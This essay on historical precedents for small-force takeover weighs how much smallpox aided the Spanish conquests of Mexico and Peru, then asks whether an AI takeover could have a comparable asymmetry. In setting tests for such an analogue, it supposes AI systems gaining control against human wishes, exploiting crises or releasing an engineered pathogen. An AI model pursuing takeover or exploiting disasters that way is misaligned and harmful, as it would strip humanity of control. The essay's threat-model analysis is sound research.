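# Whether an AI takeover would have an equivalent of the epidemics that aided colonial conquest

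## What the epidemic asymmetry was and what would count as an analogue

In the 1520s and 1530s, two small Spanish expeditions overthrew the two largest empires in the Americas, the Aztec in Mexico and the Inca in the Andes. Smallpox, which Europeans had carried across the Atlantic, killed great numbers of the defenders in the same period and left most of the Spaniards unharmed. The epidemic asymmetry is this imbalance, in which a disease does much more harm to the defenders in a conquest than to the invaders.

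People who study the risks of artificial intelligence are interested in the conquests as examples of small-force takeover, in which the attackers begin with a tiny fraction of the defenders' numbers and resources. In an AI takeover, AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and humans could not reverse it. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) used the conquests to argue that a takeover by a small AI is less implausible than people sometimes think. Several readers replied that disease had been important to the Spanish success, and he added a caveat that he later withdrew. If epidemics explain the Spanish victories, the conquests are poor evidence about attackers without one. It would still be an open question whether AI systems would have an analogue, something that helped them as the epidemics helped the Spanish.

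Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He found allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, and took the emperor hostage. The inhabitants drove him out with heavy losses in the summer of 1520, and smallpox passed through the city before he returned the next year. He came back with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors, by Kokotajlo's figures, and took the city.

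Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague. He seized the emperor, Atahualpa, who had come to meet him under a promise of peace, gave orders through him for some months, and then killed him. The Spaniards then governed through puppet rulers while they put down revolts. Kokotajlo took this outline largely from Wikipedia and said he was not a historian, so researchers who have studied the role of disease are a better source on it.

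### Why smallpox spared the Spaniards

In sixteenth-century Spain almost everyone caught smallpox as a child. *Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe* (McCaa, 1995) surveys medical writers, one of whom thought it remarkable that he knew a man who had reached twenty without having had it. Survivors rarely catch the disease again, so almost all the adults on a Spanish expedition were immune. Protection gained by surviving an infection or, in later centuries, by vaccination is called acquired immunity. In central Mexico nobody had been exposed to smallpox before the spring of 1520. Historians call an outbreak in such a population a virgin-soil epidemic.

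When smallpox reaches a population for the first time, everyone lacks protection, rather than mostly children as in places where it is always present. McCaa supposes that children made up a third of the Mexican population. On that assumption, the death rate for the whole population would be three times the European rate, before counting any other factors that made the epidemic worse.

Iceland is the clearest illustration because its people were European, and their ancestry did little to protect them from smallpox once acquired immunity had lapsed. The island had too few inhabitants for the disease to persist there. When it returned in 1707 after a long absence, it killed about 18,000 of roughly 50,000 people in a single year, according to David Jones (2003) in *Virgin Soils Revisited*.

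Inherited resistance, by contrast, would mean that generations of smallpox deaths had favored genes that helped Europeans survive the disease, so that a Spanish child who had never been exposed to it would still have been more likely to survive than a Mexican child. Antibodies don't provide this, because each person makes them in response to their own infections, and a mother's antibodies protect her infant only for a while. The evidence for inherited resistance to smallpox is thin. Jones points out that the disease probably reached Europe only in the second or third century AD, which he thinks was too late for natural selection to produce a decisive difference by the sixteenth. Researchers who studied the Yanomami, an Amazonian people with little outside contact, found normal immune responses to measles and to a range of vaccines. McCaa also finds no proof of a genetic advantage against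 smallpox, though he suspects that genetic factors of some kind, perhaps the uniformity of Native American populations, played a part. The question may never be settled, because Europeans and Native Americans had mixed for centuries before anyone could test it.

How many of the sick die also depends heavily on their circumstances. Hunger, overwork and displacement weaken the immune system, and people with severe smallpox need someone else to fetch their food and water. McCaa cites a re-analysis of an epidemic among the Hopi of the American Southwest in 1898–99. Of 421 infected people who accepted care, 24 died, or 6 percent. In a settlement about half that size that declined care, 163 died, or 74 percent. The two groups chose their treatment, so other differences between them may explain part of this twelvefold gap, but nursing is the obvious candidate for most of it. *The Plague Apocalypse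 Is Us*, an article in the magazine American Indian, makes the same point about an epidemic in colonial New England that left almost no one strong enough to provide basic needs. The colonist William Bradford estimated that 950 out of 1,000 people died.

These sources of vulnerability worsen one another. Nursing collapsed in Mexico because no adult had acquired immunity. The Franciscan friar Motolinía wrote that since everyone fell ill together, people could not look after each other and there was nobody to make bread. McCaa thinks later smallpox epidemics killed fewer people partly because survivors of the earlier ones were well enough to help. So a good part of the deaths came from the breakdown of care in households and towns, among people who might have survived the virus if somebody had brought them water.

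### Crosby's thesis and Jones's reply

The historian Alfred Crosby gave the virgin-soil thesis its standard form in 1976, when he wrote that populations with no previous contact with a disease are "immunologically almost defenseless" against it. Later writers went further and said that Native Americans had no immunity. Jared Diamond wrote in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the best-known popular version, that they had "neither immune nor genetic resistance". Crosby's own position was milder. He stressed malnutrition, lack of childhood exposure and the chaos of colonization, and he ended his article by reporting a scientific view that Native Americans probably never had any special susceptibility apart from that caused by their environment.

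Jones divides the thesis into four claims. He accepts that enormous numbers of Native Americans died, that introduced diseases were the main cause, and that Native Americans had no previous exposure to at least smallpox, measles and influenza (tuberculosis and pneumonia were already in the Americas). He disputes the fourth claim, that this lack of exposure is what made the epidemics so deadly. He grants that it probably contributed, but rejects the idea that the state of people's immune systems made mass death inevitable, whatever the invaders did.

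His main evidence is how much the outcome varied. Demographers use a die-off ratio, the population before contact divided by the population that survived. The ratio was as high as 58 to 1 along the Peruvian coast, a loss of about 98 percent, and 3.4 to 1 in the highlands, a loss of about 71 percent. Huamanga, another region of Peru, lost only 20 percent between 1532 and 1570. The Maya of Lamanai, whom the Spaniards colonized heavily, died at higher rates than the more isolated Maya of Tipu, and the Navajo grew steadily in number after Europeans arrived. Bad conditions could also kill people from the Old World, who were supposedly hardened against disease. At Jamestown, 80 percent of the colonists died between 1607 and 1625, and smallpox mortality among Union soldiers in the American Civil War came close to 40 percent.

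The variation is real, but it does not isolate social causes as well as Jones would like. In both Peru and Mexico the ratios follow altitude, which affects both how people live and which diseases can spread (malaria, another import, does best in warm lowlands). Jones also acknowledges the other weakness, that even the low ratios are enormous. A high baseline everywhere could reflect either a biological vulnerability common to Native Americans or a shared experience of hunger and upheaval, and he calls both positions defensible.

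*The Empire of All Maladies*, on the history site Bunk, rejects the disease thesis more strongly than Jones does. It argues that the thesis "simply doesn't hold up" and shifts blame for mass killing from calculated warfare and theft to invisible, chance forces. It adds that Indigenous scholars had contested the thesis for decades while few people listened. The complaint about blame is fair, and Jones shares much of it. But as a claim about what people died of, the rejection goes further than Jones's evidence supports, since he finds accounts of appalling epidemics from Quebec to Peru, some among groups that colonization had barely touched.

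In the simple version of the virgin-soil thesis, the epidemics were outside luck, and we can at least imagine the conquests without them. If Jones is right, the invaders caused some of the deaths by taking food, labor and land. Those deaths were a result of conquest, so they don't make it a weaker precedent for an AI takeover, and we should discount the conquests less for epidemic luck. Jones's argument also suggests that an attacker might not need any built-in advantage over the defenders if it could break the arrangements by which they feed and nurse each other, because an ordinary hazard would then do far more damage.

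Chronology limits how much this explains about the victories of Cortés and Pizarro. Forced labor and the seizure of land mostly came after the Spaniards had won. The epidemic of 1520 spread through many towns they did not yet govern, and it reached Tenochtitlan after the inhabitants had driven them out. By Jones's own account, smallpox reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did. He can point to malnutrition in both empires, but it predated the Spaniards' arrival. So vulnerability caused by conquest probably explains much of the century-long population decline, but much less of the outbreaks that helped the two expeditions. Jones gets the chronology wrong when he suggests that Tenochtitlan might have borne smallpox better if it had struck after Cortés's retreat instead of during the siege. In the accounts McCaa gathers from the Nahua, the people of central Mexico, the outbreak came after the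 retreat and months before the siege.

### Five tests for an analogue

"AI's version of smallpox" could mean almost anything that harms people and helps an AI takeover. A full analogue has to meet five tests, each based on a feature that made the epidemic asymmetry useful to the invaders.

1. It harms humans much more than AI systems. A disaster that hurts both sides in proportion leaves the balance of power about where it was.
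2. The attacker did not have to plan it. Planning takes resources that a small force lacks, and preparations can give the attacker away.
3. It comes before or during the contest. Harm that arrives later can make a victory permanent, but it cannot explain the victory.
4. It damages leadership and coordination as well as numbers. An empire of several million that loses a third of its people still outnumbers 500 invaders by thousands to one, so deaths alone do not close the gap.
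5. It spares what the attacker needs. An invader who relies on local allies, or on the labor of the people he conquers, loses something each time one of them dies.

Smallpox in Mexico is the example to measure the tests against. McCaa estimates that between a tenth and a half of the native population died, perhaps near the middle of that range, while childhood immunity protected the Spaniards. But this immunity came from having already had smallpox, so it did not divide the two armies. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards made up at most slightly more than one in eighty of the force that attacked Tenochtitlan. Their allies were as exposed as their enemies. The asymmetry protected the small group in command of the attacking coalition.

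Nobody planned the smallpox epidemic in Mexico. The disease arrived with an expedition that Cortés's superiors had sent to arrest him and stop the conquest. A Spanish judge who sailed with the fleet reported in August 1520 that Cuban Indians aboard had passed smallpox to the people of the mainland, while many later chronicles blame an enslaved African man. Neither account describes deliberate infection.

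The timing was nearly ideal for Cortés because the epidemic struck between his expulsion and his return. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the Aztec ruler whose forces had expelled the Spaniards, after eighty days in office, and it also killed lords in other towns. Cortés told the Spanish emperor that native leaders were asking him to name replacements for the dead, which gave him a say in who governed towns he hadn't fought.

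Smallpox falls clearly short only on the last test. It did not harm the land, the buildings or the Spaniards' horses, but it killed Maxixcatzin, the lord of Tlaxcala who had persuaded his people to stand by Cortés after the retreat. Cortés was lucky that this happened after their loyalty was secure. In the longer run, the colonists lost labor. Cortés had been licensed to explore and to bring back captives to work in Cuba, not to conquer Mexico. The colonists wanted captives because disease and brutality had already destroyed most of the islands' native population. As Jones notes, colonists later enslaved Africans to do the work of the Native Americans who had died.

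If the colonial epidemics pass one of the tests only in part, an AI analogue should not have to pass all of them perfectly. Some tests also matter more than others. A factor that harms both sides equally, or arrives after the contest is over, does not help explain a takeover, but one that destroys part of what the attacker wanted can still help it win.

### Why a weapon is not an analogue

A weapon can cause the same harm as an epidemic and still not be an analogue. Someone has to design, make and deliver it, and each step takes resources, can fail, and may alert the defenders. Smallpox required none of this from the Spaniards. They could not produce the disease and had only a folk idea of how it spread, which they described with the word *pegar*, "to stick".

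An engineered pathogen released by AI systems would not be a strict analogue of the 1520 smallpox epidemic in Mexico, because the attacker would be relying on its own abilities. The two would look similar, since the pathogen would sicken people and leave machines unharmed. But the case for worrying about such an attack has to rest on evidence about what AI systems can build and deliver, and the conquest of Mexico provides none either way. A strict analogue would help even an attacker that could not build such a weapon, so finding one would change the estimate of how strong an AI system has to be before it is dangerous.

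An unplanned disaster still counts as an analogue if the attacker deliberately exploits it, because the test is where the harm comes from. While the epidemic spread through the Aztec towns, Cortés's men rested in Tlaxcala and began building ships to attack the island capital. AI systems that took advantage of a crisis they had not caused would be in the same position. Damage that an attacker causes unintentionally is harder to classify. Spanish demands for food and labor, for example, made later epidemics deadlier. That damage passes the test because it was unplanned and took the Spaniards no extra effort, but only invaders who already had considerable control could have caused it.

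## What epidemics did in Mexico in 1520 and in the Andes before Pizarro

Smallpox reached the Aztec capital after Cortés had already won a great deal in Mexico and lost most of it again. In the Andes, if an epidemic helped Pizarro, it did so several years before he marched inland. The evidence for Mexico is better, because historians have eyewitness accounts from both sides and can date most of the events to within a few weeks. For the Andes, they rely on chroniclers who mostly wrote decades later and who disagree about what the Inca emperor died of.

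### Mexico before and after smallpox

By the spring of 1520 Cortés had allied with Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and occupied Tenochtitlan, where he was holding its ruler, Moctezuma, hostage. Disease played no part in this, since historians on all sides agree that smallpox first reached central Mexico in April or May of that year. The dates below are McCaa's, except those of the siege, which are the usual ones.

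- **April–May 1520.** Pánfilo de Narváez lands near Veracruz with the expedition that Cortés's superiors had sent after him. Smallpox breaks out on the coast.
- **30 June.** Cortés fights his way out of Tenochtitlan, and Cuitláhuac's forces nearly destroy his army. The Spaniards remember it as the Noche Triste, the "sad night".
- **By September.** Smallpox has moved about 150 miles inland, to Tepeaca and Tlaxcala.
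- **Late September to late November.** The outbreak in Tenochtitlan lasts sixty days and then moves on toward Chalco, a province to the southeast.
- **Late November or early December.** Cuitláhuac dies, and his young relative Cuauhtémoc succeeds him.
- **January 1521.** Cortés returns to the Valley of Mexico to prepare his attack.
- **May to August 1521.** The Spaniards and their allies besiege Tenochtitlan and take it.

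Smallpox had not yet reached the capital on the night of the flight, and Cortés lost. That was the only time he fought the city's full strength before an epidemic had struck it, which is some evidence that he needed one. The evidence isn't strong, because his men were trapped inside an island city and he planned the second attack quite differently. He also began to recover before smallpox could have helped him much. The Tlaxcalans took him in, and he then defeated the Aztec forces at Tepeaca and won the town's submission. His letter to the Spanish emperor on 30 October does not mention smallpox. McCaa suspects that native lords were already dying by then and that Cortés was waiting until he could justify naming their successors. Or the epidemic may not yet have changed his position enough to be worth reporting.

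Whether smallpox killed Cuitláhuac depends largely on when he died. The historian Francis Brooks, who argued in 1993 that the epidemic was minor, put the death at the end of August or of September, apparently by counting sixty or eighty days from the Spaniards' flight. Smallpox had barely reached the city by the end of September, so either date would make it an unlikely cause. The annals of Tenochtitlan, written in the Aztec language, Nahuatl, count the eighty days from his installation in the month of Ochpaniztli and place his death at the end of the month of Quecholli, near the end of the outbreak. The annals' dates are consistent with their count. Aztec months had twenty days and Quecholli was the third month after Ochpaniztli, so a reign from the first day of Ochpaniztli to the last day of Quecholli would have lasted exactly eighty days.

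They also give smallpox as the cause of death. The accompanying drawing shows his shrouded corpse surrounded by small globes, which a nineteenth-century Mexican historian read as the symbol for the disease. Peter Martyr, a chronicler in Spain who died in 1526, also reported smallpox, and he did not take this from any surviving letter of Cortés. The evidence for smallpox here is about as strong as it could be for any individual diagnosis from the period.

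It is harder to say how weak the city's warriors still were when the siege began, since the outbreak had ended about six months before. The fullest Nahua account is in the Florentine Codex, a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled from the testimony of elders who had lived through the war. Its last sentence on the epidemic has two quite different translations. In James Lockhart's, which McCaa prefers, the disease had greatly weakened the warriors. In an older one, which Virginia Tech's *Aztec Account of the First Smallpox Epidemic* reprints, the warriors were by then able to recover. The elders then described warriors in boats showering the Spaniards with arrows in the first fighting of the siege.

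The evidence of weakness is better for January. Bernal Díaz, who served under Cortés and wrote his memoirs in the 1560s, recalled that the army entered Texcoco, a city across the lake from the capital, without a fight. He thought one reason was that many warriors there had not yet recovered from smallpox.

The disease also killed Cortés's allies, though nobody recorded how many. Diego Muñoz Camargo, a Tlaxcalan historian of mixed descent, wrote in the 1580s that the epidemic of 1520 must have been the greatest of the three that struck his province that century, because more people had been alive to catch it. When the Tlaxcalan lord Maxixcatzin died, his people disagreed about who should succeed him. Díaz, excerpted in Virginia Tech's *Smallpox in Mexico*, writes that Cortés chose a legitimate son of Maxixcatzin, and that the other lords offered to cut timber for Cortés's ships.

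Cortés went further in Chalco, a province he had not conquered. Its lord died of smallpox a few days before Spanish and Tlaxcalan troops arrived to drive out the Aztec garrisons. The chieftains brought the dead man's two sons to Cortés and asked him to divide the province between them. He gave the elder son Chalco and more than half of the subject towns, and the younger son the rest.

In Díaz's stories about Tlaxcala and Chalco, the dying lord tells his heirs to obey the Spaniards because they are destined to rule the country. Díaz or his informants probably embellished these speeches, and Cortés had his own reasons for presenting the appointments of the lords' successors as favors that the natives had begged of him. But the vacancies were real. Chimalpahin, Chalco's native historian, separately names several of its lords who died of smallpox in 1520, along with a ruler's adviser and a ruler's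 son.

### How many people died in 1520

Brooks called the epidemic "a mild attack of smallpox", like those in Europe at the time, and denied that any catastrophe took place. He compared the accounts of Cortés, Díaz, Sahagún, the friar Motolinía, and Cortés's secretary, Francisco López de Gómara, and concluded that the reports of mass death were not independent. In his view, Motolinía shaped his story to match the ten plagues of Egypt, López de Gómara copied Motolinía, and Díaz copied López de Gómara.

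*Was the 16th century a demographic catastrophe for Mexico?* (McCaa 1995) lists Angel Rosenblat, William Sanders and Enrique Florescano among the other scholars who discounted the epidemic. Sanders recognized no major epidemic before 1540. McCaa objects that Rosenblat ignored the evidence on 1520 and that Sanders did not consider it. Brooks did consider it, so his argument needs a proper answer.

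McCaa says he had some sympathy for Brooks at first but lost it as he read the sources. He is most convincing when he argues against the claim that later writers copied Motolinía. Motolinía has one anecdote about smallpox, López de Gómara has three and Díaz has five, so the later writers must have had other information. Motolinía never mentions the ruler Cuitláhuac, so nobody can have copied the story of Cuitláhuac's death from him.

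The highest death toll attributed to Motolinía also comes from a corrupt text. Brooks relied on the *Historia*, which somebody, probably in Spain, had hastily abridged from the friar's *Memoriales*. The *Historia* reports that more than half the people died in most provinces, while the *Memoriales* reports that half died in some provinces and a little fewer in others.

The abridger also cut a passage in which Motolinía listed how Mexico's plagues differed from Egypt's, which he would have been unlikely to write if he was bending the facts to fit the Bible. Wieser (2023), in *The Ten Plagues of the New World*, takes the comparison as a hint that Motolinía doubted whether the victims deserved their punishment. Wieser also argues that doctors, friars, conquerors and native intellectuals all explained the epidemics in ways that supported their own position in colonial society. If so, readers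 have to allow for motive in all of these sources, not just the friars' accounts.

Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón, the judge who reported on the outbreak in August 1520, saw only its first weeks, because Narváez had forced him onto a ship by the middle of May. He is a good witness to how the disease arrived and to serious harm near the coast, but he saw nothing of the highlands. Cortés is a good witness to the deaths of lords, since he appointed some of their successors. But he wrote only half a page about smallpox in about 250 pages of letters, and he used it to justify those appointments.

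Sahagún's elders said that people lay in bed unable to turn over, and that many starved because there was nobody to feed them. The elders gave no numbers, and they remembered lighter cases, with a few scattered pustules, in which not many died. Brooks took the passage as evidence that the death toll was low, but to do so he had to set aside its repeated statements that a great many people died.

The Nahuatl annals give a rough sense of how serious the 1520 epidemic was, because the annalists picked out the most important events of each year. The annals of Cuauhtitlan record only two epidemics in the century before the Spaniards came, and both lasted more than a year. Smallpox usually passes through a town in a couple of months, yet several annalists chose it as the event to record for 1520. The annalist at Tecamachalco recorded the smallpox for that year and left out the conquest. But Brooks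 could point to the annals of Tlatelolco, which have some 4,000 words on the conquest and two lines on the epidemic.

Very few eyewitnesses estimated what proportion of the population died. Bernardino Vázquez de Tapia, who fought in the siege, told the Crown in the early 1540s that the epidemic had killed more than a quarter of the native people, including many warriors and captains, and that this had shortened the war. He was asking for a reward, which would normally give him a reason to make the enemy sound strong, so his admission that the deaths helped the Spanish is somewhat more credible. But he can only have been guessing at the number.

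McCaa deliberately gives a wide range for the share of people killed by the 1520 epidemic, from a tenth to a half, and refuses to argue over whether the true figure was a fifth, a quarter or a third. *Demographic catastrophe and its causes* gives a fifth to a half for the capital alone. McCaa also thinks the epidemics of 1545 and 1576 probably killed a larger share of the people alive at the time.

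Recent genetic work is relevant to the upper end of this range. In July 2026 geneticists published smallpox genomes from the remains of two people in northern Chile, the first ancient smallpox genomes from the Americas. The virus had been losing genes for centuries, and Zimmer (2026), in the *New York Times*, reports that these losses may have made it deadlier, and that it may have reached its modern severity only in the 1700s. Brooks may therefore have been right that European smallpox was mild in 1520, but it was not necessarily mild in Mexico, where adults had no acquired immunity.

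A milder virus makes the highest estimates harder to believe. The severe form of smallpox killed around 30 percent of the people it infected, according to allAfrica's *Can an Ancient Virus Be Brought Back to Life?*. If that form had infected everyone in central Mexico, and the sick had received ordinary care, about 30 percent of the population would have died. A weaker strain could have killed as many only if hunger and the collapse of nursing had raised the death rate, and they would have had to raise it much further to kill half. A loss of between a fifth and a third seems most likely, but nobody counted the dead, so 15 or 40 percent cannot be ruled out. Brooks's claim of a mild attack is much harder to reconcile with the number of rulers who died and with what the annalists chose to record.

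### What killed Huayna Capac

In the usual account, smallpox reached the Inca empire before the Spaniards did. It killed the emperor, Huayna Capac, in the north of his realm in the 1520s, and his heir, Ninan Cuyochi, died at about the same time. According to the encyclopedia entry *Huayna Capac*, this left the succession unclear, and two other sons, Huáscar in Cuzco and Atahualpa in the north, began a civil war that badly weakened the empire just before Pizarro arrived.

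Disease could travel ahead of the invaders. The Cakchiquel Maya of Guatemala, whose annals Virginia Tech also reprints, recorded a plague that began before the first Spaniards entered their capital in April 1524. In Mexico, smallpox took three to five months to cover the roughly 300 miles from Veracruz to the capital, by the figures in *Demographic catastrophe and its causes*. At that pace, an unbroken chain of infection would have covered the roughly 2,000 miles from Tenochtitlan to Quito in two or three years, soon enough to arrive before Pizarro. But the chain may not have stayed unbroken through the thinly settled forests of lower Central America. *Telltale DNA*, from the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service, CIDRAP, notes that some historians favor another explanation, that earlier Spanish expeditions brought the virus to the northern and eastern parts of South America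 and it spread from there.

*Why Blame Smallpox?* (McCaa, Nimlos and Hampe Martínez 2013) calls the written evidence for smallpox in the Andes before 1558 "thin and contradictory". It consists almost entirely of brief references in chronicles, and few of the chroniclers state outright that Huayna Capac died of smallpox. McCaa is unlikely to be habitually skeptical about smallpox, since he defended the Mexican epidemic against Brooks. According to the paper, a range of sources establishes Cuitláhuac's death from smallpox, but there is no equivalent for Huayna Capac's.

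Part of the reason is that the Incas had no writing. They kept records on knotted cords called quipus, many of which were probably destroyed. McCaa and colleagues cite a 1565 description of the Inca ruler Titu Cusi Yupanqui as a man of about forty with some smallpox marks on his face. He would have been born around 1525, so the marks might come from an epidemic in his infancy, but he could equally have got them in the outbreak of 1558–59.

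The chroniclers disagree about the emperor's illness. Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa wrote that he fell ill with fevers, but that others said it was smallpox or measles. In Garcilaso de la Vega's version, he bathed in a lake and then had chills and fevers that grew worse over several days. A later historian inferred from this that he had "intermittent fevers", a term that usually meant malaria. *Ao germe o que é do germe* (Martínez Castilla, 2020) quotes a chronicle in which he hides inside a rock for fear of death, then dies of measles and smallpox together. According to the Interamerican Institute's summary of his survey, the Peruvian historian José Toribio Polo thought that most of the best-qualified authors favored smallpox, but he counted Sarmiento, who was plainly unsure, among them.

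Among modern writers, Kiracofe and Marr make a case in a research report for the Interamerican Institute that Huayna Capac died of bartonellosis, an infection native to the Andes that sand flies carry. If he died of a local disease, then a disease brought by the Spaniards did not kill him or start the civil war.

The dates don't agree either. Polo put the epidemic in 1525 or a year or two earlier, according to the Interamerican Institute, and CIDRAP dates the emperor's death to 1527. PBS's *The Conquest of the Incas* puts his death in the spring of 1528, when the disease was spreading through his camp near Quito. The date affects how the disease could have arrived. Pizarro's men could not have brought an infection by sea in 1524, but they might have by 1528, after their scouting voyage along the coast.

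An emperor and his heir who both fall ill and die within a short time look like victims of something contagious, which supports the usual account. Sarmiento also named relatives of the emperor who had already died in Cuzco, far to the south. Together, these deaths suggest an epidemic, and their timing suggests a European one, but they don't establish which disease it was.

Ancient DNA might eventually settle the question, and the discovery in Chile was the first real step. The researchers tested bone from 13 people in an Inca-period cemetery at Camarones and found smallpox DNA in a woman in her early thirties and a man of 18 to 20. The virus belonged to an extinct lineage that split from the European branch around 1296. In Trinity College Dublin's *Ancient genomes reveal how European colonisation brought smallpox to the Americas* (2026), Shigeki Nakagome, one of the geneticists, calls it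 the first molecular confirmation that smallpox came to the Americas in the colonial period. The only earlier published evidence for smallpox in sixteenth-century South America was a 2024 study in which Khrystyne Tschinkel diagnosed the disease in two toddlers from lesions on their bones. Diagnosis from visible signs can be wrong. Zimmer describes a child's body in Italy that researchers had long taken for the oldest physical evidence of smallpox there, until DNA tests showed hepatitis B, which can cause a similar rash.

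The Chilean genomes do not settle how the emperor died. The two people they came from died between about 1492 and 1631, and most of that period falls after Pizarro's arrival. According to allAfrica, the DNA cannot show who brought the virus, how it reached the valley, or whether it killed either person. Even the marks on their skin may come from arsenic in the local rivers. Scientific American notes that chroniclers' descriptions cannot always identify a pathogen, but the DNA shows that at least some of the sickness in the colonial Andes was smallpox.

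Tschinkel also points out that archaeologists have not found the bodies. If millions of people died, their remains should be somewhere, but so far the deaths are known almost entirely from colonial writings. The best numbers cover only the years after the conquest, when forced labor and food shortages were also doing harm. R. Alan Covey, an archaeologist who studies the Incas, told CIDRAP that census data from the 1570s show the population fell by about half in some thirty years.

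### Pizarro at Cajamarca

Pizarro landed in 1531 and marched inland the next year. In November 1532, at the highland town of Cajamarca, his 168 men ambushed Atahualpa's retinue and took him prisoner. Despite an epidemic several years earlier, Atahualpa had an army nearby that vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. They succeeded by seizing the one man everyone else obeyed.

The earlier deaths mattered because they led to a war. By the time Pizarro captured him, Atahualpa's side had been fighting Huáscar's for years, and provinces that the Incas had annexed by force were also rebelling. Pizarro found allies among the factions that opposed Atahualpa, and executed him in 1533.

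The claim that disease helped Pizarro has three parts: a European disease reached the Inca empire in the 1520s and killed the emperor and his heir, their deaths brought on the civil war, and the war made the conquest easier. The last two are well supported. The first is plausible, but nobody has shown that the disease that killed the two men was European. If it wasn't, Pizarro was still lucky to arrive during a civil war, but that is an ordinary kind of luck for an invader. Inca nobles had fought over power before, and an emperor could have died without a clear heir in any decade. This would affect how much to discount the conquest of Peru as a precedent for AI takeover, because succession crises are far more common than virgin-soil epidemics.

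### From disease to conquest

Disease could have helped the invaders by several routes, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Route | Mexico | Andes |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer fighters | Good evidence of deaths and weakness, little that this decided the siege | Weak |
| Dead leaders | Strong | Strong for the deaths, weak for smallpox as the cause |
| Disputed succession | Moderate, with disputes among allies and an untested ruler in the capital | Strong for the civil war, with the same doubt about its cause |
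| Hunger | Strong during the outbreak, weak for the siege | None specific to the years before Pizarro |
| New alliances | Moderate, since most had other causes | Good evidence that Pizarro used the factions, less that disease created them |

Killing enemy fighters is the most obvious way smallpox could have helped Cortés, but probably one of the less important. His native allies were as exposed as his enemies, so if smallpox killed a third of the Aztecs and a third of the Tlaxcalans, the ratio between them stayed the same. The Tlaxcalans may have had a small advantage because the disease reached them a few weeks earlier and they could recover sooner. That would fit what Díaz remembered about Texcoco in January, but the advantage can hardly have mattered by May. Vázquez de Tapia may well have been right that the deaths shortened the fighting, but smallpox had also killed fighters on his own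 side.

The death of a single leader can change a war, but there is some evidence that smallpox killed relatively few lords in Mexico. Motolinía wrote in the *Memoriales* that it killed mainly the poor and children, and that the siege killed the lords. The annals record many dead rulers partly because annalists named almost nobody else. But smallpox could disrupt the elite without striking it especially hard. If the disease killed a quarter of adults at every rank, about a quarter of the towns in central Mexico needed a new lord within a few months, when such vacancies would normally have been spread over decades.

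The Aztec empire was badly placed to cope with this. According to McCaa, a new Aztec ruler customarily raided the subject towns soon after taking office to show them that they still had to obey. Cuauhtémoc, the third ruler in well under a year, had no chance to do so. He sent gold to some local lords, excused others from tribute and posted garrisons, while Cortés won over the subject towns one at a time, often by negotiation. A military history quoted by McCaa describes the Spanish victory as more political than military and attributes it partly to the deaths of two kings. Smallpox can explain only one of those deaths, because Moctezuma died during the fighting in June 1520.

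Hunger killed many people in the capital during the outbreak. By the summer of 1521, however, the besiegers were cutting off the city's food and water. Motolinía counted the war, pestilence and famine of 1521 as one disaster, and there is no good way now to separate the hunger caused by disease from that caused by the siege.

Most of Cortés's alliances had causes other than smallpox. Tlaxcala had joined him in 1519, and Chalco wanted his help against the Aztec garrisons on its land. But the epidemic left several of the towns on his side with lords who owed their position to him, which made the alliances more reliable. It may also have brought in some towns that would otherwise have waited to see who won, though the evidence doesn't show which.

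*Epidemias e colapso demográfico no México e nos Andes do século XVI* (Waizbort and Porto, 2018) recounts an argument for giving disease a larger role than this, made by Alfred Crosby, the historian behind the virgin-soil thesis. Crosby accepted that steel, guns, horses and native disunity had all helped the Spaniards. But he argued that these advantages should have faded, and asked why the defenders did not do much better once they had their own horses and guns and had worked out new tactics.

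Hennessy (1993), in *The Nature of the Conquest and the Conquistadors*, writes that the Spanish advantage in weapons shrank once the weapons became familiar. Cannons were clumsy and needed dry powder, and some Spaniards gave up their armor for the padded cloth that the Aztecs wore. He also lists peoples the Spaniards could not conquer quickly, or at all. Conquering Yucatán took forty years of guerrilla war. In northern Mexico, the Spaniards fought the nomadic Chichimecs, also for forty years, and finally made peace through conciliation. The Araucanians of southern Chile acquired horses and held out until the 1880s.

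These peoples presumably had no more prior exposure to smallpox than the Aztecs. Those who lived in small, scattered groups may have caught less of it, so the comparison is imperfect. But many of them also had no single ruler whose death or capture could bring down everyone else. Hennessy also points to the resentment that peoples paying tribute to the two empires already felt before smallpox arrived, which the Spaniards exploited so that their native allies conquered other natives.

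## Whether conquests helped by epidemics should count for less as precedents

Smallpox probably helped Cortés, and an epidemic of some kind may have helped Pizarro. How much this weakens their conquests as precedents depends on whether the Spaniards would have won anyway, and on how likely a later attacker is to get similar help. Kokotajlo and his readers argued about both points in 2020.

### The argument from the conquistadors

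Kokotajlo was responding to a view he had heard from people he respected, including the AI researchers Katja Grace and Paul Christiano. In his summary, an entity needs more power than the rest of the world combined to take over the world, so it must start out as something like a major state or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. One version, which he called the China argument, is that China is far more capable than any individual human and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than any human.

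He offered the conquistadors as counterexamples. His argument has five steps.

1. They started with a tiny share of the power. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had, and most of the fighting was over before Spain sent much help.
2. Their advantages were real but modest. If Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left, Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. He guesses that the missing factor was skill in strategy and diplomacy, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests.
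3. They had other handicaps. They knew little about the empires they attacked, and they fought among themselves.
4. Their success was not a fluke. Several men from one small region, within a few decades, defeated much larger powers on different continents, so there was probably a common cause.
5. An AI might therefore take over with technology and cunning that were better than its opponents', but not enormously better.

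Kokotajlo concluded that such conquests are "occasionally possible". Disease could undermine the second and fourth steps of the argument. It offers another explanation of how modest advantages could have been enough, and it explains why two of the successes came so close together, since Old World diseases were spreading through the Americas for the first time.

### Barnett's objection and the caveat

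Matthew Barnett, who writes about forecasting AI, made the disease objection in the comments. In his reading, historians such as Alfred Crosby and Jared Diamond agree that disease was the main reason the American empires fell. He accepted that small groups with slight advantages can sometimes take over large areas, but he worried that readers would conclude that slight advantages are often enough by themselves.

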